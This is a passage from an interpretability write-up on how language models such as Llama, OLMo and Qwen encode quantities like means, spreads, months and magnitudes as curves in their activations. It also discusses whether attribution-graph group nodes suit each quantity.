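The activations at the commas nevertheless form smooth curves. One curve follows the mean from 300 to 700 with the spread held fixed, and another follows the spread with the mean held fixed. Similar shapes appear in other Llama models and in the LFM and OLMo families. If the mean of the numbers suddenly switches from 300 to 700, the predicted mean adapts quickly, but the predicted spread first widens and takes about 300 tokens to settle.

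Steering also works better along the curve than along a straight line. At the midpoint of a straight line between the activations for 300 and 700, the predicted mean is near 500, but the spread is too wide. Steering along the curve shifts the mean and keeps the spread close to its original value. This intervention acts on the last layer, so it provides little evidence about how the model arrives at its estimate.

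The curves for the mean and the spread can't be added together. When the researchers summed the two shifts to predict activations for new combinations, the predictions missed the true averages. A graph with two group nodes that contribute independently would have the same error. It would need one node with both coordinates, and researchers would have to measure the combined surface directly.

### Failing to find a manifold

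Other work does find that models arrange numbers by size. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in the same five sentences and measured the distances between their activations. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B, the difference between two numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while the difference between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. The same pattern held in Mistral-7B and, more weakly, in Qwen2.5-7B. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) also describes a compressed number line, using a different method.

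These studies don't directly refute Bassi and Tomar's negative result because they used different models, but the choice of data could explain that result. Bassi and Tomar labeled numbers in web text by order of magnitude, so 1,000 and 9,999 have the same label, as do prices, populations and years of that size. Averaging over such a mixture could hide an ordered curve. A negative result would be more convincing if researchers first planted a known curve in the activations and confirmed that the method can recover it.

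Researchers can find evidence against a specific geometric claim by testing its predictions. The work on weekdays moved activations to points between two days and found almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. This is evidence against a continuous weekday circle in Llama. A failed search for a curve would be weaker evidence, because the search method might have missed it.

Finding a curve doesn't show that the model uses it. Cacioli shifted Llama's activations along a direction for magnitude while the model compared quantities. The shift had a small effect at layer 5, about four times that of random directions, but almost none at layer 23, where the geometry was clearest. The model may still use those later representations in ways that a linear shift doesn't reveal.

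### Where a group node would help

Feucht and colleagues could recover the circles for months and weekdays at the word that names the month or day. At the final token, they could not recover them reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition at layer 18. A month circle could therefore represent several latents at the start and end of an attribution graph, with nodes for ordinary number circles in between.

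Nodes with a single value may be enough for choosing the larger of two numbers. Qwen makes this choice mostly along straight directions, and Hindupur and colleagues traced much of the comparison to 12 neurons.

| Quantity | Most suitable node on present evidence |
|---|---|
| Characters in a line, length of a string | Group node, with other latents kept alongside |
| Mean and spread of a list of numbers | One node for both, so far supported only near the output |
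| Month or weekday | Group node where the word is read and near the answer |
| Which of two numbers is larger | Single values |
| Table column | Possibly a single value, since the averages lie near a line |
| Indentation, table row | Single latents until someone tests the geometry's effect on the output |
| Order of magnitude of numbers in ordinary text | Single latents, because the evidence conflicts |

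Letters and ages could be added to the cases in the second row, because Wurgaft and colleagues steered them successfully along curves, but only at a late layer. Nearly all of these quantities are numbers or have a natural order. Facts such as element 13 being aluminum still need single latents.
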